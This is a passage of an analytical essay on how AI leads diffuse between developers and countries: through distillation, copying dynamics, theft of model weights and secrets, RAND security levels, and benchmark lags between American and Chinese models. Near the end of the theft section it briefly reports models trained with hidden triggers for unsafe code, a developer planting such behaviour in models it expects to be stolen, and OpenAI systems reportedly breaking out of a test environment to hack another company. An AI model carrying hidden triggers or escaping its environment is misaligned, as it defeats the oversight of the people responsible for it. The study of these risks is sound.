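Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so export controls still limit it. This is a good argument about the training done after the data is collected, especially reinforcement learning. It is weaker for collecting the data, because Claude's answers are generated on chips that Anthropic uses, so the follower can use some of the leader's compute for the price of a subscription.

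### How the accused replied

None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment at the time. They quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and described distillation as a widely used way to compress models.

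China's commerce ministry responded to the September advisory by calling the allegations groundless and threatening countermeasures if Washington acted on them (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused the United States of a double standard.

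The ministry has a point about American developers. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* mentions that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for allegedly copying song lyrics to train Claude, which Anthropic defends as fair use. But this double standard has no bearing on whether Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts. For the balance between rivals, the legal question matters less than whether the copying took place and how much the Chinese companies learned from it.

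### Catching a leader that stops

The follower equation from Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, introduced earlier, puts all these channels into a single term, δ × (A − B), where A is the leader's capability and B the follower's. Suppose the follower's own research adds a steady amount, a, each month. If the leader stops, the gap G = A − B then shrinks at the rate a + δG. Solving for the time at which the gap reaches zero gives

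catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

G₀ is the gap when the leader stops, and u is the ratio of copying to own research at that moment.

In Gan's scenario, the follower is six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from copying, so u is about 4.4. With δ at 10.6 per cent a month, the formula gives nearly 16 months. In Gan's full model, the follower needs only 12 months, because its own research more than doubles in speed as its compute and capability grow.

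A follower that depends less on copying catches up sooner with a leader that has stopped advancing. Gan varies the share of the follower's initial progress that comes from copying, while keeping its initial speed and six-month lag the same. When that share is 41 per cent instead of 81, the follower catches up in 7.6 months instead of 12, because its own research, unlike copying, does not slow as the gap closes.

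### Following a leader that keeps going

Suppose instead that the leader advances at a steady pace, v. Each year the gap widens by v and narrows by a + δG. It stops changing when the two are equal, so

v = a + δG, which gives G = (v − a)/δ

In the earlier example, v was 10 points a year, a was 4 and δ was 0.5, which gave a gap of 12 points. If AI doubles both research paces, to 20 and 8, the follower's own research falls short of the leader's by 12 points a year instead of 6. Copying makes up that difference only when the gap has grown to 24 points, so the follower ends up twice as far behind even though it copies twice as many points a year.

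| Case | Leader's pace | Follower's own pace | δ | Steady gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 12 | 1.2 years |
| Both paces double | 20 | 8 | 0.5 | 24 | 1.2 years |
| Only the leader's pace doubles | 20 | 4 | 0.5 | 32 | 1.6 years |
| Both paces and δ double | 20 | 8 | 1.0 | 12 | 0.6 years |
| Both paces double and δ halves | 20 | 8 | 0.25 | 48 | 2.4 years |

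When both paces double, the time lag stays at 1.2 years, because the leader covers the wider gap at twice the speed. The gap widens gradually from 12 to 24, getting halfway in about 1.4 years.

The last two rows of the table differ only in how copying responds when research speeds up. If copying speeds up as much as research does, the gap stays the same size and the lag halves. If the leader becomes more secretive at the same time, the gap quadruples.

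### What could weaken copying

Leading developers already publish less than they used to. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, data and training method. Publishing less slows copying, but the o1 case suggests that a rival can learn a lot even from a sparse announcement.

A developer can also use a new model internally for longer before it releases it. Gan's equation has no such delay, but adding one is simple. Suppose followers can copy only what the leader released, which is h years behind its internal systems. Copying then acts on a gap that looks smaller by v × h, and the true gap settles at

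G = (v − a)/δ + v × h

A six-month delay raises the gap in the first row of the table from 12 points to 17, and in the second row from 24 to 34. In both cases the time lag grows by six months. The same delay therefore widens the capability gap more as research gets faster. The leader also loses revenue, because it earns nothing from customers on a model that it keeps to itself.

Restricting a model to selected customers is a milder form of holding it back. Anthropic released its Mythos models this way, but offered some of the same capabilities to the public in Fable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers eight months of misuse, and only one of its cases, a distillation case, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. This is consistent with restriction working, but the report covers selected cases that Anthropic detected, and copiers had less time to target newer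 models. According to Engadget, the American agencies say that Moonshot took significant data from Fable to train its Kimi K3 model. Holding back the strongest model gives limited protection if a slightly weaker one is on sale.

Developers can also make their outputs less useful to copiers. Help Net Security reports that the agencies suggest showing less of the reasoning, varying the style of answers, or quietly switching suspected copiers to a weaker model. A developer that wrongly suspects a paying customer would give them worse service without telling them. The agencies also warn that Chinese companies test the quality of the answers they receive to detect such defences. Blocking accounts has limited effect too, since one proxy network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those it lost.

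No developer can stop distillation alone, because a follower can use whichever strong model is easiest to access. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation, though Anthropic says antitrust rules get in the way. Forethought expects a government would have to block many profitable sales to stop diffusion. In its example, American AI systems teach workers in German factories to build better robots. American companies would compete fiercely for such business, and the robots and the factories that make them would be in Germany.

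Even successful secrecy only modestly extends how long a leader can stop before its rival catches up. In Gan's full model, halving δ raises the time the follower needs to catch a halted leader from 12 months to 14.9, because the last part of the catch-up depends mostly on the follower's own research.

### What could strengthen copying

AI could also make reverse engineering faster. A follower's AI systems could read everything a leader publishes, propose ways the leader might have got a result, and test many of them in parallel. Copying suits AI better than original research does in one respect, because the follower already knows the result it wants and can check whether it has reached it. The tests still need compute, so a follower with few chips would gain less.

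There is some evidence that this has begun. According to Exame, Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude for AI research more broadly, including work on reinforcement learning and model design. In Gan's equation, such help narrows the gap in two ways, by raising both the follower's own pace, a, and δ. Forethought raises the possibility that American companies could instruct their AI systems not to help foreign companies copy new technology. This would not stop a follower that had its own capable research model.

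## Theft of model weights and research secrets

A leader that publishes little and guards its outputs can still have its models or methods stolen. Theft can close much of the gap between the leader and its rival at once, whereas other kinds of copying close it gradually. How long the gap stays closed depends partly on what the thief took.

### What a thief gains

Stolen weights give the thief one finished model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that to run it, the thief needs only compute and knowledge of the model's architecture, which it might infer from the weights. Training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million, while running such a model at the time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

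Stolen algorithmic secrets give the thief a better way to build later models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who stole this method before it was published would have had no new model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. They would still have needed compute, data and engineers. Secrets also go out of date, some within weeks and others after years.

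A rival that stole all the leader's secrets would still stay behind if it had less compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that recent algorithmic progress has been about threefold a year and that training compute has grown about fivefold a year, for a combined rate of about 15-fold. At that pace, a rival with the leader's methods but a seventh of the leader's training compute would be about nine months behind.

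Model weights become more valuable to a thief once AI does AI research, because a stolen model can then help build its successor. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that if rivals can immediately steal such models, a developer that gives much priority to safety risks being overtaken.

### How often theft has to recur

A small lead, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the rivals, grows at the rate (p − 1) × g − δ. A theft cuts the lead but need not change that rate. With p at 1.2, growth of 5.6 a year and no other diffusion, the rate is 1.12 a year. If a theft leaves a gap of 0.1, so that the leader is still about 10 per cent ahead, the gap a year later is

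0.1 × e^1.12 ≈ 0.31

which is a lead of about 36 per cent. The next table shows how large the ratio gets just before the next theft, if every theft cuts the gap back to 0.1.

| Time between thefts | Ratio if the gap grows at 0.28 a year | Ratio if the gap grows at 1.12 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.12 | 1.19 |
| 1 year | 1.14 | 1.36 |
| 2 years | 1.19 | 2.6 |
| 3 years | 1.26 | 18 |

The slower rate corresponds to growth of 1.4 a year. At that rate, a theft every three years keeps the rivals fairly close, but at the faster rate, staying that close takes about one a year. The figure of 18 is a rough guide, because the formula applies to small leads and the table holds the growth rate fixed.

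A single theft buys the follower a limited amount of time:

time bought = ln(gap before ÷ gap after) ÷ growth rate of the gap

If a theft cuts the gap from 0.5 to 0.1, the gap takes about 17 months to grow back at the faster rate and nearly six years at the slower one. If parity is stable, the gap does not grow back, and the theft only speeds up a convergence that would have happened anyway.

A gap of 0.1 is also an optimistic assumption for the thief, because it equals less than a week of progress when capability grows at 5.6 a year. A thief that needed a month to get the stolen model running would start 0.47 behind, and a year later the leader would be about four times as capable as the thief.

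*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, includes a fictional theft of this kind. Chinese intelligence expects only one chance to steal the leading American developer's weights, because the company will tighten its security afterwards. Chinese intelligence therefore waits for a better model instead of taking the current one, and steals it in early 2027, but the American company soon makes new algorithmic advances and moves further ahead. The scenario illustrates why one theft may not be enough to keep up, but it is not evidence of what Chinese spies can do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately avoid estimating the value of any particular theft.

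### Five levels of security

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels for protecting model weights, drawing on interviews with 32 experts. Each level describes the attackers a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Good practice throughout the company, with weights on a few monitored systems |
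| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, and two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights cut off from outside networks except when serving users, and eight independent layers |

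The most capable states can mount more than 100 operations a year that SL4 should stop, but only a handful that would take SL5 to stop. Moving from SL3 to SL4 might therefore make thefts by states much rarer, though still possible.

The levels are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed most about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is a first version of a standard for data centres at that level, but much work remains between the standard and a working data centre.

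Model weights are easier to protect than research secrets because the weights are large files. If hardware limited all outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, copying a two-terabyte model would take 200 days. An employee could pass on an important research idea in a short conversation, perhaps without meaning to.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five similar levels for protecting secrets and recommend dividing the secrets among researchers so that few people know all of them. At the highest level, researchers would work only in isolated buildings, face travel restrictions and perhaps live on site. No researcher could work in more than one of the most sensitive areas, although AI research often requires combining ideas from several.

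Such rules could slow the leader enough to cancel their benefit. In the earlier example, secrecy that halved diffusion but slowed the leader from 10 points a year to 7 would leave the steady gap unchanged at 12 points.

### What developers claim and outsiders find

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists model weight security among the elements it finds across twelve developers' policies. The companies make modest claims about their actual security. Google DeepMind said it had reached SL2. In 2025, Anthropic said it was well protected against most attackers, but excluded state programmes that specifically target it. xAI said its security would stop a motivated attacker who was not working for a state. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* finds DeepMind's claim credible and xAI's very implausible, and notes that neither company justified its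 claim.

Outside estimates are similar. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of a talk by a former Anthropic security employee, put most developers at security level 2 or 3 and estimated that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development. In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly level 3. The difference may reflect real improvement or a more generous judgement. The speaker in *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and weights, says that companies do not publicly state their levels, so these are informed estimates, not inspection results.

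If the estimates are right, a capable state that tried could probably steal a leading developer's weights, perhaps more than once. This judgement about what states can do does not show that any state has done it.

### The known cases

There is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a leading closed model. This is only weak evidence that none has done so, because a successful thief would keep quiet and the developer might not notice the theft.

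The best-documented theft of AI secrets was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Starting in May 2022, he copied confidential files to a personal account for about a year. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, but did not include model weights. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding later founded a company in China and circulated a document proposing to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform.

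In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice had highlighted his application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he said he planned to help China build computing infrastructure on a par with the international level. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that he would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to the talent programme after that period, towards the end of 2023.

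Linwei Ding's trade-secret convictions stand. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than twelve months in prison, about twice the top of the standard range. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned his business network.

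The case shows that an insider could keep taking valuable files for about a year, but it doesn't show that any rival caught up as a result. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports the defence's argument that many employees and contractors could see much of the material, and that nobody had proved any commercial use. The jury still convicted the engineer, but if access was that wide, Google's secrets were more exposed than one theft suggests. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Judge Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling, though at sentencing he called it systematic and brazen. A state's intelligence service could presumably steal more effectively.

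RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently: a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both leaks came through outsiders the developers had given access to, not through state hacking.

Other incidents fall short of a theft of frontier weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported 2023 breach in which a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned about the company's technology. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Such access differs from having a copy of the weights because the developer can cut it off. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* reports that intruders reached some partly built models at Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other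 companies, but does not mention a frontier developer's weights.

Accusing a company of distillation is different from accusing it of stealing weights. OpenAI says Moonshot extracted hidden reasoning from its models, but according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI also says Moonshot did not hack its systems.

### Whether automated research would stop the leaks

Tom Davidson, in his essay for Forethought, thinks it might be extremely hard for a leading country to keep its technology from spreading, partly because spies and hackers are difficult to stop. A reply to the essay argues that leaks would fall sharply if one country got well ahead in an intelligence explosion:

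1. Spies work at human speed, so they would not get faster when AI made research faster.
2. AI systems would replace the people who know the secrets, leaving spies with nobody to recruit.
3. A developer could stop its AI systems from leaking more easily than it could stop an industry full of people.
4. The developer's better AI would make it harder to hack.

Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline once AI replaced the people. But he thought they accounted for only a small part of diffusion, and that publication and sales probably mattered more. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much a follower's progress depends on theft.

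The first step of the argument is strong for secrets that people carry. Suppose a spy needs six months to deliver a method. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the leader's algorithms will be about 1.7 times as efficient by the time the method arrives as they were when the spy set out. If progress is ten times as fast, they will be about 240 times as efficient. The argument is weaker for weights, because a hacker can copy a file before anyone understands what is in it.

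### Who would still have access

Replacing researchers with AI would not remove every insider. Executives, security staff, data-centre technicians, contractors and government officials might remain, and they would not need to understand a file to help a thief copy it. Former researchers would also remember the methods in use when they left, though fast progress would soon make those methods outdated.

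Cutting the number of insiders would still help a great deal. If each person with access independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking in a year, a leak is almost certain with 1,000 people but has only about a 10 per cent chance with 20. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because spies would concentrate on the 20. (The probabilities are invented.)

Automating research would also make strict secrecy easier. AI systems that do research don't travel, change employers or discuss their work with friends, so a developer could keep them in an isolated data centre without imposing most of the restrictions that human researchers would resent. The secrets would then be in files and perhaps in the systems' weights. They would be easier to guard there than if they were spread among thousands of employees, but one successful break-in could expose all of them.

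Developers cannot yet assume that they can control their AI systems. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that OpenAI's systems broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company.

### Whether stronger AI favours attack or defence

Better AI can help attackers find weaknesses and help defenders repair them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that many developers' safety frameworks anticipate capabilities that could help attackers more than defenders. The frameworks describe a risk that developers are preparing for and do not measure which side AI has helped more so far.

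A leader has some advantage in defence because it can use its best model to examine its own systems before any rival has a model as good. But RAND stresses that strong protection against one type of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. AI might rewrite vulnerable software in days, whereas the isolated buildings and vetted staff needed for the highest level of protection can take years to arrange. If software research suddenly accelerated, a leader might have to rely on its existing buildings and staff for the first months.

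The leader's advantage in defending against theft would also be small while the rivals were nearly level and grow as the leader pulled ahead. If better AI does favour the defender, theft would become harder as the follower came to need it more. A small lead that repeated theft could have contained might then grow until the follower could no longer catch up.

### Whether a thief can trust what it stole

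A thief can test a stolen model's abilities by giving it tasks, but hidden behaviour is harder to detect. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a model could be trained to write unsafe code only when it saw a particular cue, and that standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A developer could in principle plant a similar behaviour in a model it expected rivals to steal.

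The thief could limit the model to work that is easy to check, such as making programs run faster, and still gain a lot. Letting the model design its successor or access military networks would be riskier. Checking everything the model produced would reduce the risk but also slow the thief's research, so the gap could start to grow again sooner.

Stolen secrets may also be false. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list deliberate misinformation among the defences against leading state attackers. If half the training methods in a stolen archive were fake, a thief would have to test two, on average, to find one that worked. This would be most harmful to a thief that was short of compute. But the leader's own researchers would need to know which methods were fake, and any of them could tell a spy.

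## How far apart frontier developers have been since 2023

Research feedback, compute, copying and theft all affect the gap between rivals, and test scores of released models show only their combined effect. The scores now cover more than three years, long enough to see whether leads have tended to grow. The fullest record is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI includes only models with results from at least four benchmarks.

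### Changes of leader

OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months, according to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* in The Decoder. The lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

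The leading developer changed less often than the leading model. In Epoch AI's table of scores, eight of the 17 changes are one OpenAI model replacing another. From September 2024 to June 2026, OpenAI had the top-scoring model on all but 39 days, when Google led. Nine of the 17 new leaders beat the previous one by less than 2 points, a small margin given that Epoch's 90 per cent interval for a leading model is usually 3 to 7 points wide. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores higher than GPT-5.2 in Epoch's data from December 2025, but slightly lower in the 2026 edition.

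The lead can change hands often without any copying. Suppose two developers progress equally fast, each releases a model every four months, and their releases are two months apart. The lead then changes hands every two months, although neither is catching up with the other. The turnover does show that leads were usually smaller than the progress a rival made between releases.

### Who fell behind and who recovered

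The table gives the highest score among each developer's released models at four dates.

| Developer | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Early August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 126.2 | 142.7 | 155.1 | 161.7 |
| Anthropic | 121.1 | 134.3 | 150.0 | 162.5 |
| Google | 116.9 | 135.2 | 153.1 | 154.6 |
| Meta | 113.6 | 129.0 | 133.0 | 154.3 |
| xAI | not scored | 130.8 | 146.9 | 153.9 |
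| Mistral | 118.0 | 128.8 | 135.3 | 142.5 |
| Best Chinese developer | 117.0 | 133.1 | 146.5 | 157.3 |

Several developers came back from far behind. Anthropic was 8 points behind the leader at the end of 2024 and took the lead in June 2026. xAI went from 12 points behind in December 2024 to less than 1 point behind in July 2025, then fell back to about 9 behind. Meta was only 1 point behind in July 2024, but its Llama 4 models of April 2025 were nearly 12 behind. A year later, its Muse Spark model was 6 points behind the leader at the time. These recoveries should have been very difficult if leads of 8 to 12 points strongly helped the leader pull further ahead.

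The French company Mistral did not recover, going from 2.5 points behind in July 2024 to about 12 in May 2025 and 19 in April 2026. It could download the same open-weight models as everyone else, and by April 2026 the best of them scored about 8 points higher than Mistral's own. Free access to a rival's weights was evidently not enough to keep a developer near the front.

Of the recent changes, Google's fall from 2 points behind to 8 looks most like a lead starting to compound. But Epoch's table lists only smaller Gemini models after February 2026, so it may be missing Google's best work. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also narrowed the Chinese gap over the same months, even though Moonshot had far less compute than Google.

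By August, America's lead over China depended on two companies. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max both scored higher than any released model from Google, Meta or xAI, although the uncertainty intervals overlap.

### The lag of Chinese and open-weight models

Epoch AI has measured how far Chinese models trail American ones, and how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a similar comparison for hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later estimate based on Epoch's cyber index. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, published in late 2026, gives the newest general estimate of the Chinese lag.

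| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese behind American | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| 80,000 Hours | Chinese behind American | Late 2026 | 6.5 months |
| Epoch AI | Open behind closed | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open behind closed | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Open behind closed, cyber | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
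| AISI | Open behind closed, cyber | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open behind closed, cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The open-weight lag rose slightly on the general index and fell on AISI's cyber tests, so there is no clear trend. The lag AISI measured also depends on the task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from few tests. It also says that neither result predicts how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight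 model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Averages over several years can hide long lags at the start. On WeirdML, a separate benchmark, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that it took more than a year for an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, to match GPT-4. DeepSeek took only four months to respond to o1 with R1, though R1 did not fully catch up.

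From September 2024 to February 2026, American developers set ten new records in Epoch's scores, and a Chinese model later matched each one. The wait averaged 6.5 months for both the first five records and the last five. Individual waits ranged from under four months for Gemini 2.5 Pro to over nine for OpenAI's o3, but these are less reliable than the average. DeepSeek came within 0.6 points of o3 almost two months before Moonshot passed it, and Epoch's estimates are uncertain by several points, so the true wait for o3 could easily have been two months shorter.

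Other recent reports disagree about which way the gap is moving. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese model trailed by only 3 per cent on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Bloomberg's figure is a difference in scores on one test, while Ahmed's is a possible future lag in time.

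### From months to index points

At a rate of progress of 15 points a year, a four-month lag equals a gap of about 5 points. But Epoch AI measured the gap between open and closed models directly and found that it averaged 8 points from January to May 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11.

Most of the difference comes from a generous definition of catching up. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with a past leader if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the past leader's, the lag rose from four months to six, or 7.5 points at the same pace. Eight points corresponds to algorithms about 3.4 times as efficient, based on the relation between algorithmic efficiency and index points from Cunningham and colleagues.

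When progress speeds up, the same time lag produces a wider gap in scores. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A four-month lag therefore meant a gap of under 3 points before that date and about 5 after it.

This conversion works only if the lag and the rate of progress cover the same period. It works for the open-weight lag in early 2026 because the best score has risen in roughly a straight line since September 2024. The seven-month Chinese average covers both the slow period and the fast one, so multiplying it by 15 would overstate the gap in 2023. The acceleration alone does not show that the Chinese gap widened.

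The gap in points did not widen. In the developer table, it was about 9 points at the end of 2023, between 9 and 10 a year later, under 9 at the end of 2025 and about 5 in August 2026. Nine points took more than a year to gain at the early pace but only seven months at the later one, so the Chinese time lag could nearly halve by the end of 2025 even though the gap in points barely changed.

A model can also be only a few months behind the leader but well below it in score, if the leader has just jumped ahead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses another index, from the company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, a score GPT-5.4 had reached only 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

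### What the record can distinguish

If leads compound, the same developer should stay in front, and its lead in points should grow by more with each release. If leads level out, a gap that a breakthrough opens should shrink afterwards.

The release of o1 is the best single test of whether a lead lasts. In December 2024 it put OpenAI 7.5 points ahead of the next developer, the largest lead at any of the four dates in the table. R1 cut that to 3 points in January, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut it to 1 in February. Google took the lead at the end of March, so OpenAI's large lead in a new method disappeared in fifteen weeks. The record suggests that the leading American companies tend to draw level with one another. Chinese developers have mostly followed at a distance, without catching up or falling further behind.

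Leads could still be compounding slowly. If index points measure the logarithm of capability, a 2-point lead growing exponentially at 0.28 a year, the slower rate in the earlier examples, would reach only 2.6 points after a year. The scores are too uncertain to detect so small a change. At the faster rate of 1.12 a year, the lead would reach 6 points, and Epoch's table shows no developer whose lead kept growing that fast.

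Even real convergence has several possible causes. Followers may copy well, rivals may have similar amounts of compute and the same suppliers, or research feedback may have been too weak for a lead to grow, whatever the followers did. A steady gap alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year and a follower stays 8 points behind. If the follower's own research adds 7 points a year, copying must supply the other 7, which requires a diffusion rate δ of about 0.9 a year. If the follower's own research adds all 14, δ could be zero.

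Similar computing power could explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stayed close to each other, but not why Chinese developers stayed close to them, since the US has roughly 16 times as much computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese developers must have copied a lot, used their chips much more efficiently, or both. Mistral's decline suggests that copying works only for a trailing developer with enough resources to build on what it copies.

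Every case is consistent with AI having only a weak effect on the speed of its own development. Most of the record comes from a time when people led nearly all AI research, as they still did at Anthropic in February 2026. It is good evidence that rivals can stay close under those conditions, but we can infer little from it about what happens once AI does most of the research.

### Errors in the public scores

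Developers do not always release their best models, so public scores can understate a lead. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that selected partners were using it to find software flaws before its public release. Mythos Preview has no score in Epoch's table, where OpenAI led until June, so Anthropic may have had the stronger model weeks before the index showed it. If both rivals hold models back for three months, the comparison is only out of date, but if the leader alone does so while scores rise 14 points a year, its true lead is 3.5 points larger than it looks.

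Tests also make the gap look smaller when scores are near the maximum. In Bloomberg's comparison, DeepSeek scored 81.1 on LiveBench and Anthropic 83.4. DeepSeek's score was only 3 per cent lower, but if 100 is a perfect score, it lost 14 per cent more points than Anthropic did. The Business Times also reports that only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index had found the gap between the best American and Chinese models largely closed, when Epoch's index still put it at nearly 8 points. A small project at SPAR, a research programme, found that the measured gap varied nearly fivefold depending on the metric. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that people keep describing China as catching up although evaluations consistently put it months behind. Both descriptions are easy to support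 because there are so many measures to choose from.

Some benchmark scores overstate the follower's ability more than the leader's. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. SPAR found that scores reported by developers themselves were 5 percentage points higher on average than independent results, but this excess did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers, so self-reporting should distort the gap between leader and follower less.

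The pauses of 2026 add errors in both directions. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its models for release. At the recent pace, two weeks of progress is about half a point, which is too little to detect. A pause of several months would narrow the true gap even if the follower learned no faster. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Shelving the release narrows only the measured gap, because OpenAI still has the model and may be able to use it for research.

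### How a compounding lead would look

A widening gap is not enough to show that a lead feeds on itself. Mistral fell behind by about 9 points in the ten months to May 2025 and by another 7.5 in the following year. The gap grew more slowly in the second period, which is more typical of a follower with fewer resources than of a self-reinforcing lead.

Suppose instead that a 2-point lead grows exponentially, at a continuous rate of 1.12 a year. It would reach 3.5 points after six months, 6 after a year and nearly 11 after eighteen months. A lead that grew by a steady 1.5 points every six months would reach 3.5, 5 and 6.5 points at the same dates. Because scores are uncertain by several points, outsiders could hardly tell exponential from steady growth in the first year.

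A widening gap would be convincing evidence that self-improvement was putting the leader further ahead if the rival had similar compute and was still releasing its best models, and if the gap widened in the same steps on private tests. The best score should also start to rise faster than its steady 14 points a year, without a matching jump in the leader's compute or staff. The time lag between the two would give little warning, because it can shrink while the gap in points grows. Scores for unreleased models on a fixed private test would show the change sooner, since a leader could complete a round of self-improvement before releasing anything.

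## From an AI lead to economic dominance

American developers lead Chinese ones by about six or seven months. A lead like that makes a country richer than its rival only if the country puts its AI to work before the rival has equally good AI. In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, gaining a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. RAND's model compares the incomes of two economies, but Davidson's target is harder to reach because it is a share of world output.

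### Output that buys labour

Davidson's argument has three premises:

1. Once AI and robots can do all mental and physical work, a country can use its output to make more labour.
2. Growth then becomes faster than exponential.
3. If all countries follow the same accelerating curve, the largest economy grows fastest, and its share of world output approaches 100 per cent.

A standard formula for output shows what changes at the first step:

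Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour and A is the level of technology. With a fixed number of workers, doubling K raises output by only 23 per cent. If a country can build workers as well as machines, it can double both K and L, and output doubles too. Reinvestment alone then sustains steady exponential growth. The growth exponent p is 1 in this case, so a larger economy does not grow faster in percentage terms than a smaller one. Growth accelerates if technology also improves. If each doubling of output brings enough research to raise A by 10 per cent, each doubling takes about 9 per cent less time than the last.

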